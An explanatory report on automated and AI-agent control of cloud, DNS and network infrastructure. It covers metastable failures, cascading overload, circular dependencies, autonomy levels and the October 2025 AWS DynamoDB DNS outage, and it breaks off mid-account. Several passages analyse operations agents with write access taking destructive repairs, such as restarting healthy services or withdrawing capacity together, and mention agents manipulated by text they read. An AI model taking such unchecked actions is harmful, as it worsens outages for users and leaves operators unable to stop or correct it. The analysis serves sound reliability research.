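# AI and automated control of cloud, DNS and network infrastructure: failure risks and human intervention

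## How cloud platforms, DNS and networks are controlled, and where AI enters

Cloud platforms rent out computing power, storage and software from large data centres. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. Both depend on networks of routers and cables. Software makes most routine changes to all three, usually without a person approving each step. It adds servers when demand rises, takes faulty machines out of use, updates address records and reroutes traffic. For decades this software has followed rules that engineers wrote. More recently, operators have begun to add AI systems that can search logs, suggest the cause of a fault and, in some cases, repair it.

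The same software acts on many machines, so a mistake in it can interrupt services far from where the mistake began. Operators therefore need both automation fast enough to keep the system running and people who can see what the automation is doing, stop it and undo its work.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone opens a shop's web page on a phone, and the shop rents its servers from a cloud provider. The phone needs the address for the shop's domain name, so it queries a resolver, a server (often the internet provider's) that looks up names for users. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for the domain's ending (.com, say). Those refer it to the authoritative server, which holds the official entries for the shop's domain. The authoritative server returns a DNS record containing the name, an address and a lifetime in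 seconds. The resolver caches the record and gives the same answer to everyone who asks until that lifetime expires.

Whoever controls the authoritative records can send all the shop's customers to another data centre by changing one entry. Large cloud providers use DNS management software to make these changes. The cache lifetime limits how quickly a change takes effect. A correction reaches most users in about a minute if the lifetime is 60 seconds, but if a wrong record has a lifetime of a day, some resolvers can keep using it for a day after someone has fixed it.

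The phone's packets must now cross several independent networks. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. Each network compares the routes its neighbours announce, applies its own policy, such as preferring a cheaper partner or a shorter path, and passes its choice on. No central authority computes the route. An operator's configuration software can start or stop an announcement, and a network that withdraws the announcement for its own addresses becomes unreachable from the rest of the internet, even though its servers are still running. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI in network and cloud operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which small BGP policy mistakes spread and had system-wide effects. They also warn that the order of changes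 matters, because a network can pass through an unsafe state on its way to a correct configuration.

At the cloud provider, the request reaches a load balancer, which spreads requests over a group of servers. Software runs health checks, sending each server a small test at regular intervals, and stops sending users to those that fail. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a separate health-check subsystem that tests every node of its network load balancer and removes the unhealthy ones. The software can also take a whole location out of use and move its traffic elsewhere, a process called failover. AWS does this through DNS, steering new requests away from one of its availability zones (groups of data centres within a region). Failover helps only if the remaining servers can handle the extra load.

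Software also chooses the server that finally does the work. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, starts from a description of the desired state, such as ten copies of a particular version of a program. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), Kubernetes controllers continuously adjust the actual state to match the desired one, while schedulers and autoscalers change where copies run and how many there are. If a machine fails, its copies are replaced on other machines, and the customer may not notice.

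### Control plane, data plane and closed loop

Engineers divide these systems into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane carries users' traffic through routers that forward packets, load balancers that pass on requests and servers that answer them. The control plane sets and changes how those parts are configured. Bilal and colleagues recount how software-defined networking made the division explicit in networks by moving control out of individual devices into a controller. The division matters most when something breaks, because the data plane can often keep running on its last instructions. During the October 2025 AWS outage, virtual servers already running in the affected region stayed healthy, but attempts to launch new ones failed.

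The basic design of control-plane software has an older name, autonomic computing. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described computing systems that manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, had introduced the idea in a speech in March 2001, naming it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. In the paper's design, an "autonomic manager" monitors a resource such as a database or a storage device, analyses the measurements, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at all four steps. A cycle that runs from measurement to action without waiting for a person is a closed loop. Examples include a thermostat and a load balancer that drops a failing server.

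A closed loop works only as well as its telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces from which software and staff infer the state of a system. Logs are text messages that programs write as they run, and their format varies between components. Metrics are regular numerical measurements, such as processor load or error rate. They take few resources to collect, but different failures can produce similar numbers. Traces follow single requests from service to service, and operators usually keep only a sample of them. Bilal and colleagues therefore model operations as control of a partially observed system, in which the software acts on measurements because it cannot observe the true state directly. For instance, a failed health check may mean a dead server or a broken link between the server and the machine that tests it, and these faults need different responses.

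When a change goes wrong, operators often roll back to the earlier version or configuration. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release keeps too many objects in memory. The service slows down, the checkout service retries its calls, and the retries add load until customers' purchases fail. Restarting the payment service frees the memory but helps only for a while. Rolling back the release removes the cause, though recovery is complete only once the queues of waiting work have drained. Kephart and Chess had already imagined an automatic rollback, in which tests find faulty output minutes after an upgrade and the system reverts to the old software while another component looks for the cause.

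### Why people cannot do this work by hand

According to AWS, the DynamoDB database service alone maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region to run its load balancers. These records have to change whenever AWS adds capacity, hardware fails or traffic needs to be redistributed. A team editing them by hand would immediately fall behind, and its typing errors would go straight into the live system.

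The argument for automated control predates the cloud. Kephart and Chess begin with an October 2001 manifesto in which IBM, their employer, warned that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in computing. They observed that large databases had hundreds of settings that few people knew how to adjust, and that teams could spend weeks tracing one serious fault. Telecom operators also ran into the limits of manual control. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), a white paper from an industry association, lists among its reasons for automating the wish to offer services that need faster and more complicated responses than manual processes can give.

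So the practical choice is which kinds of automation to use and how much each may do alone. Kephart and Chess thought it "virtually impossible" to build test systems with the size and complexity of realistic ones. That difficulty remains, so some behaviour appears for the first time in live operation.

### Written rules, learned models and operations agents

Most control software follows written rules. AWS has described one example, the system that manages DynamoDB's DNS records. Its DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically produces a plan for each endpoint (the name to which customers connect). The plan lists the load balancers to use and the share of traffic each should get. A DNS Enactor then applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in three availability zones, so that losing one does not halt updates.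 The Planner uses a few numerical inputs and decides only how to divide traffic, and the system can change only one set of records.

Engineers can read and test such rules, which produce the same result when given the same inputs in the same order. But that order is hard to guarantee in a system with several independent parts, and an unlikely sequence of events between two Enactors set off the October 2025 outage. Even simple rules can interact in ways their writers did not foresee.

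Learned models base their behaviour on past data. A forecasting model can estimate the next hour's demand from previous weeks so that an autoscaler adds servers early. An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern of logs or metrics and raises a score when the pattern breaks. Usually the model produces only that number or label, and a person or a written rule chooses the response. Some models are more directly involved in control. Zhao and colleagues cite Narya, a system that predicts failures and takes preventive action to protect virtual machines, choosing from a limited set of actions whose results it can measure.

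With a trained model, an engineer can list the possible outputs in advance but cannot tell from the code which one a new situation will produce. The model depends on current conditions resembling its training data. Several of the detectors that Zhao and colleagues review assume that the training data represent normal dependencies between services, but those dependencies change whenever a team deploys something new. Log-analysis methods also ranked differently when researchers tested them on more realistic data, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a particular company's systems.

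An operations agent runs on a language model and chooses each step based on what it has just found, whereas a conventional diagnostic program follows the same steps in every incident. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a service that becomes slow after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves the recent changes, finds out who owns the service, and runs a few queries on logs, metrics and traces to separate the likely causes. It then proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic. Checks outside the agent determine whether the remedy may go ahead, first on a small portion of the system (a "canary"), with a rollback ready.

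Zhao and colleagues put the agent's choice of its next step into a formula. With words in place of their symbols, it reads:

$$\text{decision} \sim \pi(\text{causes}, \text{evidence}, \text{dependencies}, \text{knowledge}, \text{tools}, \text{permissions})$$

The agent may decide to run a query or test, take an action, call for human help or stop. Its decision depends on the causes it still considers possible, everything observed so far, the map of dependencies between services, stored knowledge such as repair manuals, the available tools and its permissions. The sign ~ means that the decision is drawn from a probability distribution, π, so the same evidence can lead to different steps. Any action must be one that the agent may take without asking a person again. More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis without expanding the set of actions it may take.

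An agent can therefore take in far more than the other controllers, including tickets, chat messages and manuals in ordinary language, and it decides far more. It can change only what its tools allow. An agent with only read access can still waste time or mislead its users, and one with write access, meaning permission to alter the live system, can also cause an outage. Bilal and colleagues list types of failure inherent in the design, including wrong diagnoses, reliance on outdated evidence and manipulation through text that the agent reads. The agent's individual steps are the least predictable of any controller described here, but an operator can still predict the limits of what it will do if something other than the language model enforces them.

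In practice, the different kinds of controller work together. Researchers who used language models directly to detect anomalies got mixed gains at high cost. Zhao and colleagues still prefer specialised models for scoring that must happen very often, and find language models more useful for interpreting alerts and linking them to recent changes. Language models are therefore mostly added on top of existing automation. When an agent uses Kubernetes to roll back a release, the older rule-based controllers still carry out the request, and any defects in them remain.

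### From advice to unsupervised action

Zhao and colleagues grade a system's authority separately from its ability, because a simple script may have more power than a capable agent. They measure authority by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision.

| Step | What the system may do | What people do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis (L0) | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Valid data, calibrated scores |
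| Copilot (L1) | Retrieve, summarise and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action | Sources, stated uncertainty |
| Read-only investigator (L2) | Choose and run its own queries | Approve conclusions and all changes | Read-only tools, query budgets, audit, a rule for stopping |
| Supervised operator (L3) | Prepare or execute a limited action after explicit approval | Authorise the action | Preview, preconditions, approval, rollback |
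| Bounded closed loop (L4) | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions of types approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | Fixed action limits, canaries, checks afterwards, an off switch |

Risk changes most between L2 and L3, where the system gains write access. At L4, people instead approve a class of actions in advance, and nobody reviews the particular case before the system acts. Bilal and colleagues define their own ladder by which tools an agent may use for reading and writing, and which checks it cannot bypass. They also separate the power to draft a change from the power to apply it, a distinction the word "agent" tends to obscure.

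In 2003, Kephart and Chess predicted that automated functions would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and later, as the technology and people's faith in it grew, make lower-level decisions and act on them. Published research on language-model systems is still mostly at the early stages of that sequence. Of the 22 such systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators and two used write access. Those two worked within restricted sets of tools or transactions, and neither came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation.

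Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operational systems and placed five in their category for limited planning and execution, four of which carried out bounded actions. None demonstrated the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. The two surveys selected and classified systems differently, so their counts cannot be combined into a rate. They also cover the research literature better than industry practice, since some companies report on their agents only in engineering posts or not at all.

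### The telecom industry's levels of autonomy

Telecom operators have their own scale, with numbering taken from the one for self-driving cars. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) runs from Level 0, where software helps with monitoring and people do everything else, to Level 5, where closed loops cover all services and domains. At Level 2, the network runs closed loops for specific units under fixed rules. At Level 3, parts of the network adjust to changing conditions through policies that operators can reprogram. Level 4 adds prediction and continuous learning across several domains. A telecom network at Level 2 can therefore act without supervision, which is the top level on Zhao and colleagues' scale.

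3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, sorts the levels of autonomous networks by who performs each task. In its table, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, the system alone handles execution from Level 2, awareness of what is happening from Level 3, and analysis and decision from Level 4. At Level 4, people and the system share the handling of "intent", meaning the goals that the network should meet.

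A claim to have reached Level 4 usually covers much less than a whole network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that TM Forum assesses one defined job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, yet it placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. In Australia, the broadband company NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson earned a Level 4 validation for handling a weather effect that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause and applies a fix, with automatic rollback and without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That qualification matters because research on 50 operators by TeckNexus, also cited by Telecoms Tech News, found none that had removed the human reviewer from the handling of exceptions.

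## Theory: how automatic control can spread a failure

An outage can begin with one failed rack of servers or one wrong setting, and how far it spreads depends largely on how the surrounding software responds. The load of the failed servers may overwhelm those that remain. An overload may sustain itself after its original cause is gone. Controllers may act on wrong measurements or undo each other's work, and repair tools may depend on the service that has failed. Engineers know all four mechanisms from conventional automation, and none requires a machine-learning model.

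### Load moves onto the survivors

Take a pool of 100 servers behind a load balancer (all the figures in this example are invented). Each server can handle 100 units of work per second, which gives the pool a capacity of 10,000. Users send 8,500 units, and the load balancer divides them evenly. When health checks remove k servers, each of the others carries:

$$\text{load per server} = \frac{8500}{100-k}$$

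The pool copes as long as the result is no more than 100.

| Servers out | Servers left | Load on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 94.4 |
| 14 | 86 | 98.8 |
| 15 | 85 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 84 | 101.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 170.0 |

The 15th loss uses up the last spare capacity, and the 16th takes the pool past its limit. If an overloaded server slows down so much that it fails its health check, the load balancer removes it as well, and the load on each of the other 83 rises to 102.4. Each removal makes the next one more likely, and the load climbs faster as the pool shrinks, even though the health check is working as its designers intended.

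If the 84 remaining servers instead reject requests beyond their capacity, they serve 8,400 units and reject 100. About 1.2% of requests fail, and the pool keeps running. The same hardware fault therefore causes either a small number of errors or a complete outage, depending on whether full servers reject excess requests.

A service needs a larger share of spare capacity when it runs on a few large units instead of many small ones. With three data centres instead of 100 servers, each must stay below two-thirds of its capacity so that if one fails, the other two can absorb its traffic. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) lists cascading overload as the effect that prolonged a Google outage in March 2019, which affected Gmail and Drive.

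### An overload that outlives its cause

In the simplest case, restoring the missing servers ends the overload, but sometimes the overload persists after the original fault has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) provides a common framework for such cases, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. A trigger starts the overload, and a feedback loop then sustains it.

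Retries are the usual example. When a program gets no answer within a set time, it sends its request again, which is sensible if the network has lost a single message. In the invented pool, the overloaded servers build up queues, and the wait grows longer than the clients' timeout. The clients then send their requests again, while the servers keep working through the old ones and producing answers that the clients discard. If every request fails and each client retries twice, 8,500 units of load become 25,500. Even if engineers repair every broken server, the pool has only 10,000 units of capacity, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying until someone throttles the incoming traffic.

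Huang and colleagues illustrate the same sequence with a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from other programs cuts its capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service remains overloaded because retries keep the load at 1,400.

Their model divides operation into stable, vulnerable and metastable states. A system is stable, meaning that it will always recover once the trigger has gone, if its normal load is below this limit:

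$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{normal}}}{w_L \times w_C}$$

Here C_normal is the ordinary capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If each request can be retried twice, w_L is 3. If nothing reduces capacity, w_C is 1, and the limit for the invented pool is 10,000/3, or about 3,333 units. At its normal load of 8,500 units, the pool is vulnerable even when every server works. Operators may have to throttle new work to below 3,333 units, about 39% of normal traffic, so that the pool can keep up even when every request arrives three times.

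A vulnerable system is still certain to recover if the amplification during the trigger stays below the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. For the pool that ratio is 10,000/8,500, so recovery is no longer guaranteed once the loop has multiplied the load by about 1.18. Amplification grows the longer the trigger lasts. Huang and colleagues therefore describe a race to relieve the overload before the loop takes hold, after which fixing the trigger no longer restores service.

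Operators accept this risk because staying in the stable state would mean buying roughly three units of capacity for each unit of work. They take a similar risk with caches. In another of their examples, a system handles 3,000 requests per second with a database that can handle only 300, because a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

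To see how common the pattern is, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they examined from inside the company. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineering errors, such as a faulty configuration change or a latent defect, helped trigger about 45% of them, and the longest outage lasted more than three days. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade fit the pattern. These cases show that the mechanism occurs outside Facebook and has contributed to some of the worst outages. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages and the researchers had to judge from incomplete accounts whether a feedback loop was present.

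There is less agreement about what a metastable failure is. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that earlier work describes the symptom, overload, and misses the cause. They model each component as a system that tries to reduce its own distance from a good state. In their simulated retry storm, a server handles 35 requests per step, clients send 30, and unanswered requests go out again every four steps. The two distances are:

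$$f_{\text{server}} = \max(0,\ Q-35) \qquad f_{\text{client}} = \max(0,\ P-20)$$

Q is the length of the server's queue, and P is the number of requests still waiting for an answer. The client side counts as settled when P is 20 or less, a threshold that comes from five spare places per step over four steps. Neither component's own actions move it further from its settled state. But a retry can lengthen the server's queue, and the client's backlog does not shrink while the server answers retries of requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a cycle of such interactions a metastable fault. They prove that a metastable failure cannot occur without such a cycle, but that the cycle alone is not sufficient, because the order in which the components do their work determines whether the failure occurs.

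Operators in more than half of the incidents in the 2022 survey shed load, and often had to guess how much. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead propose that the server keep retries in a separate queue and answer original requests first, or that clients wait longer after each failed attempt. Either change removes the failure in their model. But either must be in place before an outage, and operators in the middle of one still need to cut traffic. The proof applies only to simplified models, and the paper describes the method as a first step towards production software.

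Marc Brooker (2021) thought the original framework important but criticised its claim to novelty, since such problems were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research. Predicting these failures remains harder than describing them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and service emulators to estimate when a service becomes vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry policies permit a retry storm. It also points out that health checks and configuration updates follow the same request-and-response pattern as user traffic. A retry storm can therefore also occur in the control plane, just when operators need it to make changes.

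### Controllers that act on wrong measurements or against each other

A controller can also do damage when there is enough capacity at the start. An autoscaler described by USENIX (2020), the computing association, adds servers when processor use passes 60%, then waits 120 seconds before changing the number of servers again. The wait gives new servers time to start and affect the measured processor use. Without it, the autoscaler would respond to the same outdated measurement several times and add far too many servers.

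DNS caching can cause a similar problem. If a controller moves traffic by editing a record with a lifetime of 60 seconds and measures the result ten seconds later, most users are still using the old address. The controller may treat a correct change as a failed one and make another, so that both take effect together.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues analyse a case from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of workers active. Each worker sent it a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If the heartbeats stopped, the manager put that worker to sleep and woke an idle one. After several workers crashed, the remaining workers became so busy that they missed heartbeats, so the manager treated them as crashed and put them to sleep. Putting a worker to sleep was faster than waking a replacement, so the number of active workers fell further.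 When the replacements became active, they were too few for the load and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active workers kept oscillating even after the crashed machines had recovered.

Nobody had written an obviously faulty rule. The manager had one measurement, the missing heartbeat, for two conditions that needed opposite responses. The proposed repair leaves that ambiguity in place and changes the timing:

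$$\text{delay before sleep} > \text{time to wake} + \text{heartbeat timeout}$$

If a worker takes 60 seconds to wake and the timeout is 10 seconds (invented figures), the manager waits more than 70 seconds before it puts a silent worker to sleep, so replacements arrive before the overloaded workers leave. The researchers prove that their redesigned manager recovers, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough workers are active. The case comes from an internal report, so outsiders cannot check the reconstruction.

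Controllers with different aims can also form a feedback loop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep to cool it, but a load balancer classified the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which heated it again. Each controller's goal was reasonable, but neither had access to the other's measurement.

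Sometimes a harmful control decision is hard to recognize as one. Facebook's *Solving the Mystery of Link Imbalance* traces persistent congestion to the way cache servers reused their database connections. During a burst of queries, connections over a congested link finished last and so were the last to return to the pool. The pool reused the most recently returned connections first, so the next queries went over the same congested link. Hundreds of cache servers following this rule kept the slowest link saturated after the original problem had gone, although no single server could have filled it.

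### Repair tools that need the failed service

Services in a data centre depend on other services. ACM Queue gives the example of the file system HDFS, which depends on the coordination service ZooKeeper, which in turn depends on DNS. Each has its own timeouts and retries, so a delay in DNS can grow as it passes up to the services above. If the dependencies form a chain, engineers can repair the services one at a time, starting at the bottom.

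Suppose someone later changes the DNS software to read its configuration from ZooKeeper. The dependencies now form a circle. Everything continues to work because both services are already running, and ordinary tests show nothing unusual. The problem appears only when both are down, because neither can start without the other. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a general form of this as a bootstrap problem, in which each component can settle once its neighbours have settled, but a large enough shock leaves none of them settled.

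A milder version arises when recovery needs spare capacity that the fault has used up. Huang and colleagues describe a database cluster whose servers restarted one at a time for maintenance. Each returning server needed the others' help to catch up on missed updates, but the restarts had already increased the others' workload. The same thing happens when a cache is empty and its database is overloaded. The cache can fill only from successful database queries, but the queries time out because the cache is empty.

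A circular dependency is most dangerous when it includes the operators' own tools. An engineer may know which DNS record is wrong and what it should be, but be unable to fix it because the login service, deployment tool and staff chat all find their servers through the same DNS. Automatic rollback also fails if the controller needs that DNS to fetch the previous version. Unlike an overload, this failure does not ease when traffic falls, so operators need a way to reach their systems that does not depend on the broken service.

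### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether organisations can prevent such failures through design and management. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the character of the system, though they may be rare.

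Perrow did not expect extra safeguards to solve the problem, because each one adds connections that can fail in new ways. He also doubted that one organisation could meet the demands of both tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied organisations that did hazardous work for long periods with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants. In their account, these organisations train constantly, keep overlapping skills and duties, encourage staff to report errors, and treat small deviations as warnings. On carriers they also found a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma. The formal hierarchy governs routine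 work, but when the tempo rises, whoever has the relevant expertise makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

The disagreement is partly about what a good safety record shows, and disasters are too rare for the record alone to settle it. High-reliability researchers see a good record as evidence of skilled management, though they do not promise that accidents will never happen. Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found that American nuclear weapons had a series of near misses despite their apparently excellent safety record. He argued that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame had limited what the organisations learned from them.

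Large cloud systems have both of Perrow's properties. A load balancer can move traffic in seconds, and in the overheating incident above, the extra work from a load balancer heated a processor and set off a thermal manager. Designers rarely model this kind of link through processor temperature. Cloud operators can loosen the coupling more easily than reactor managers can, by keeping spare capacity, delaying destructive commands and letting servers refuse excess work. According to the high-reliability account, people must also practise the work they may have to take over. This conflicts with at least one operator's plans. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on reliability engineering by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, calls it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially and argues that engineers should design the limits on AI agents instead.

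### Looking for unsafe control before an outage

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT and others, turns these ideas into a procedure. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. In an article for USENIX, Google engineers list four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. Analysts then ask when each possible action would be unsafe. Every answer falls into one of four types, which the table applies to an invented operations agent that can roll back a payment service.

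| Type of unsafe action | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Fails to act when it should | Continues to search logs while payments fail |
| Takes a wrong or inadequate action | Rolls back the checkout service, though the payment release is at fault |
| Acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Restores old software before the matching database format |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | Lifts a traffic limit while the queues are still full |

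Google's example was a program that reduced the resource quotas of services that seemed not to need them. The analysts asked how it might cut a quota too far and found that the calculation of current usage could come out too low. In 2021 this happened to a critical service. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice of it, and the cut caused a significant outage. Earlier reviews had focused more on the algorithm that set the quota than on the measurements it used.

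The Google engineers say that each analysis took one engineer weeks and that the analyses together revealed hundreds of scenarios. They advocate the method and don't compare it with others, but the quota case shows the kind of fault that reviewing the algorithm alone can miss. The method also covers people. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) place an engineer's decisions and mental model in the same control loop as the production service.

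We found no published STPA of a language-model operations agent, and the closest work covers other systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of losing control of frontier AI, and restates each hazard as a rule that the system must not enter a particular state. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, with the language model and an on-call engineer among the controllers. Its hazards include unlogged model calls, unnoticed differences in model version and tampered descriptions that steer the result. An operations agent could plausibly have all three. It would also act on load balancers, DNS records and releases, which would change the measurements it uses next.

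### What an AI controller could change

So far, claims about how AI would alter the four mechanisms are mostly inferred from how the systems work. The argument for AI is that it could speed up diagnosis. If the length of the trigger decides whether an overload becomes metastable, an agent that finds the cause sooner could help end the trigger in time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a read-only system at Google that has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, recent changes and dependency maps, and attach its findings to an alert. However, two minutes is a design limit, and they report no resulting fall in the number of metastable failures. A two-minute diagnosis would also be too slow for a retry storm that starts after a timeout of a few seconds.

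Wider context could help an agent handle wrong measurements. An agent that reads both temperature and traffic might detect that a sleeping server is hot, when the load balancer had classed it only as idle. It might also detect that many servers began to miss heartbeats just as their load rose, and advise against removing them. Both depend on the telemetry being available and correct, and on the agent checking it.

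Speed is less clearly an advantage once the agent has write access. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that AI can spread a failure further and faster than a human operator, and that its reactions to anomalies may set off feedback loops. The theory suggests two ways this could happen. An agent that checks for improvement too early may act again before its first change has taken effect, like an autoscaler without a waiting period. In a metastable failure, rolling back the faulty release does not restore service, because retries now sustain the overload. An agent that concludes from this that its diagnosis was wrong may then restart healthy services and remove the remaining capacity.

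In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software incidents, starts from Ashby's law, the cybernetics principle that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. He grants that this complexity might let agents do general operations work, and that they will probably fix many faults, but it also makes them hard for people to predict. He fears an incident in which agents make several failed repairs before anyone steps in. Staff would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more. Boris Tane, whose proposal to put agents first in line for alerts prompted the article, expects an agent to call a person when it meets something new. They disagree about whether an agent can recognise the limits of its understanding during an unfamiliar failure. Hochstein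 offers a forecast and an analogy with aircraft automation, but no measured rate of such incidents.

Unpredictable actions also make the theoretical tools harder to use. Farahbakhsh and colleagues look for metastable faults by checking how each action of one component can affect the next component. Engineers can do this for a cluster manager with two commands, but they cannot list in advance the actions of an agent that writes its own commands, unless its tools allow only a short, fixed set.

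Using copies of the same model adds a risk that they all make the same mistake. If a reviewer misjudges a certain kind of fault 5% of the time (another invented figure), three reviewers whose errors are independent would all be wrong in 0.0125% of cases, or one in 8,000. Three copies of one model with the same instructions and evidence may all be wrong in nearly 5%. Random variation in their answers reduces the overlap somewhat, but they still share any gaps in training. Agents that act on the network can also fail together. If agents in 20 regions misread an alert in the same way, they may all withdraw healthy capacity at once, including in the regions that were supposed to take over the traffic. The size of this effect for operations agents is an open empirical question.

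Finally, an agent can add to a circular dependency, because it needs a running language model, a network path to that model, credentials and telemetry. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure behind such models, describes large models spread over clusters of specialised processors, with start-up delays of tens of seconds to minutes when a service has scaled down to zero. If the agent's model runs in the region the agent is supposed to repair, the agent can do nothing until the region has recovered enough to run it.

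## Outages caused or spread by conventional automation

AWS and Microsoft have each published enough about one large outage for outsiders to follow it step by step. The AWS outage was in October 2025 and the Microsoft outage was in November 2026. AWS describes only software that follows written rules, and Microsoft has said that AI agents played no part in its outage. Together, the two outages involved most of the mechanisms that the theory predicts.

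### AWS, October 2025: an old plan overwrites a new one

AWS's customers use the DynamoDB database directly, and many of AWS's own services use it to keep track of their work. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the DNS record for its endpoint in Northern Virginia became empty. Programs that looked up the endpoint's name got no address, so they could not open new connections even if DynamoDB's servers were working.

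The DNS Planner, which writes plans, and the three Enactors, which apply them, produced the record. According to AWS, an Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one by one, retrying any that another Enactor is updating until it succeeds. This process is normally quick enough that the result of the check is still valid at the end.

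That night one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. While it was retrying, the Planner issued many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these to every endpoint and then began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. The table uses invented plan numbers to show how the two Enactors interfered with each other.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan behind the DynamoDB record |
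|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 and starts work | Idle | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying on other endpoints | Applies plan 60 to every endpoint | 60 |
| 3 | Reaches the DynamoDB endpoint and writes plan 10 | Starts its clean-up | 10 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 10 as far too old | None, so the record is empty |

Each Enactor followed its rules. The transactions in Route 53 ensured that an endpoint received a complete plan, but not that the plan was current. A second age check at the time of the write would have prevented step 3, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have prevented step 4.

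Running three Enactors in separate zones did not protect against this fault, because all three followed the same logic and wrote to the same records. Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS state as the source of the outage at 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after it began. By 1:15 AM, their temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM, 157 minutes after the start, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as cached records expired.

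### Failures that followed the DNS repair

The outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, ending at 2:20 PM. The DNS fault lasted for only 18% of that time, and queues and health checks account for most of the rest.

The first queue formed in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers. The DropletWorkflow Manager, the subsystem that manages EC2's physical machines, holds a lease on each one and maintains it by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the DNS outage and the leases gradually expired. EC2 does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease.

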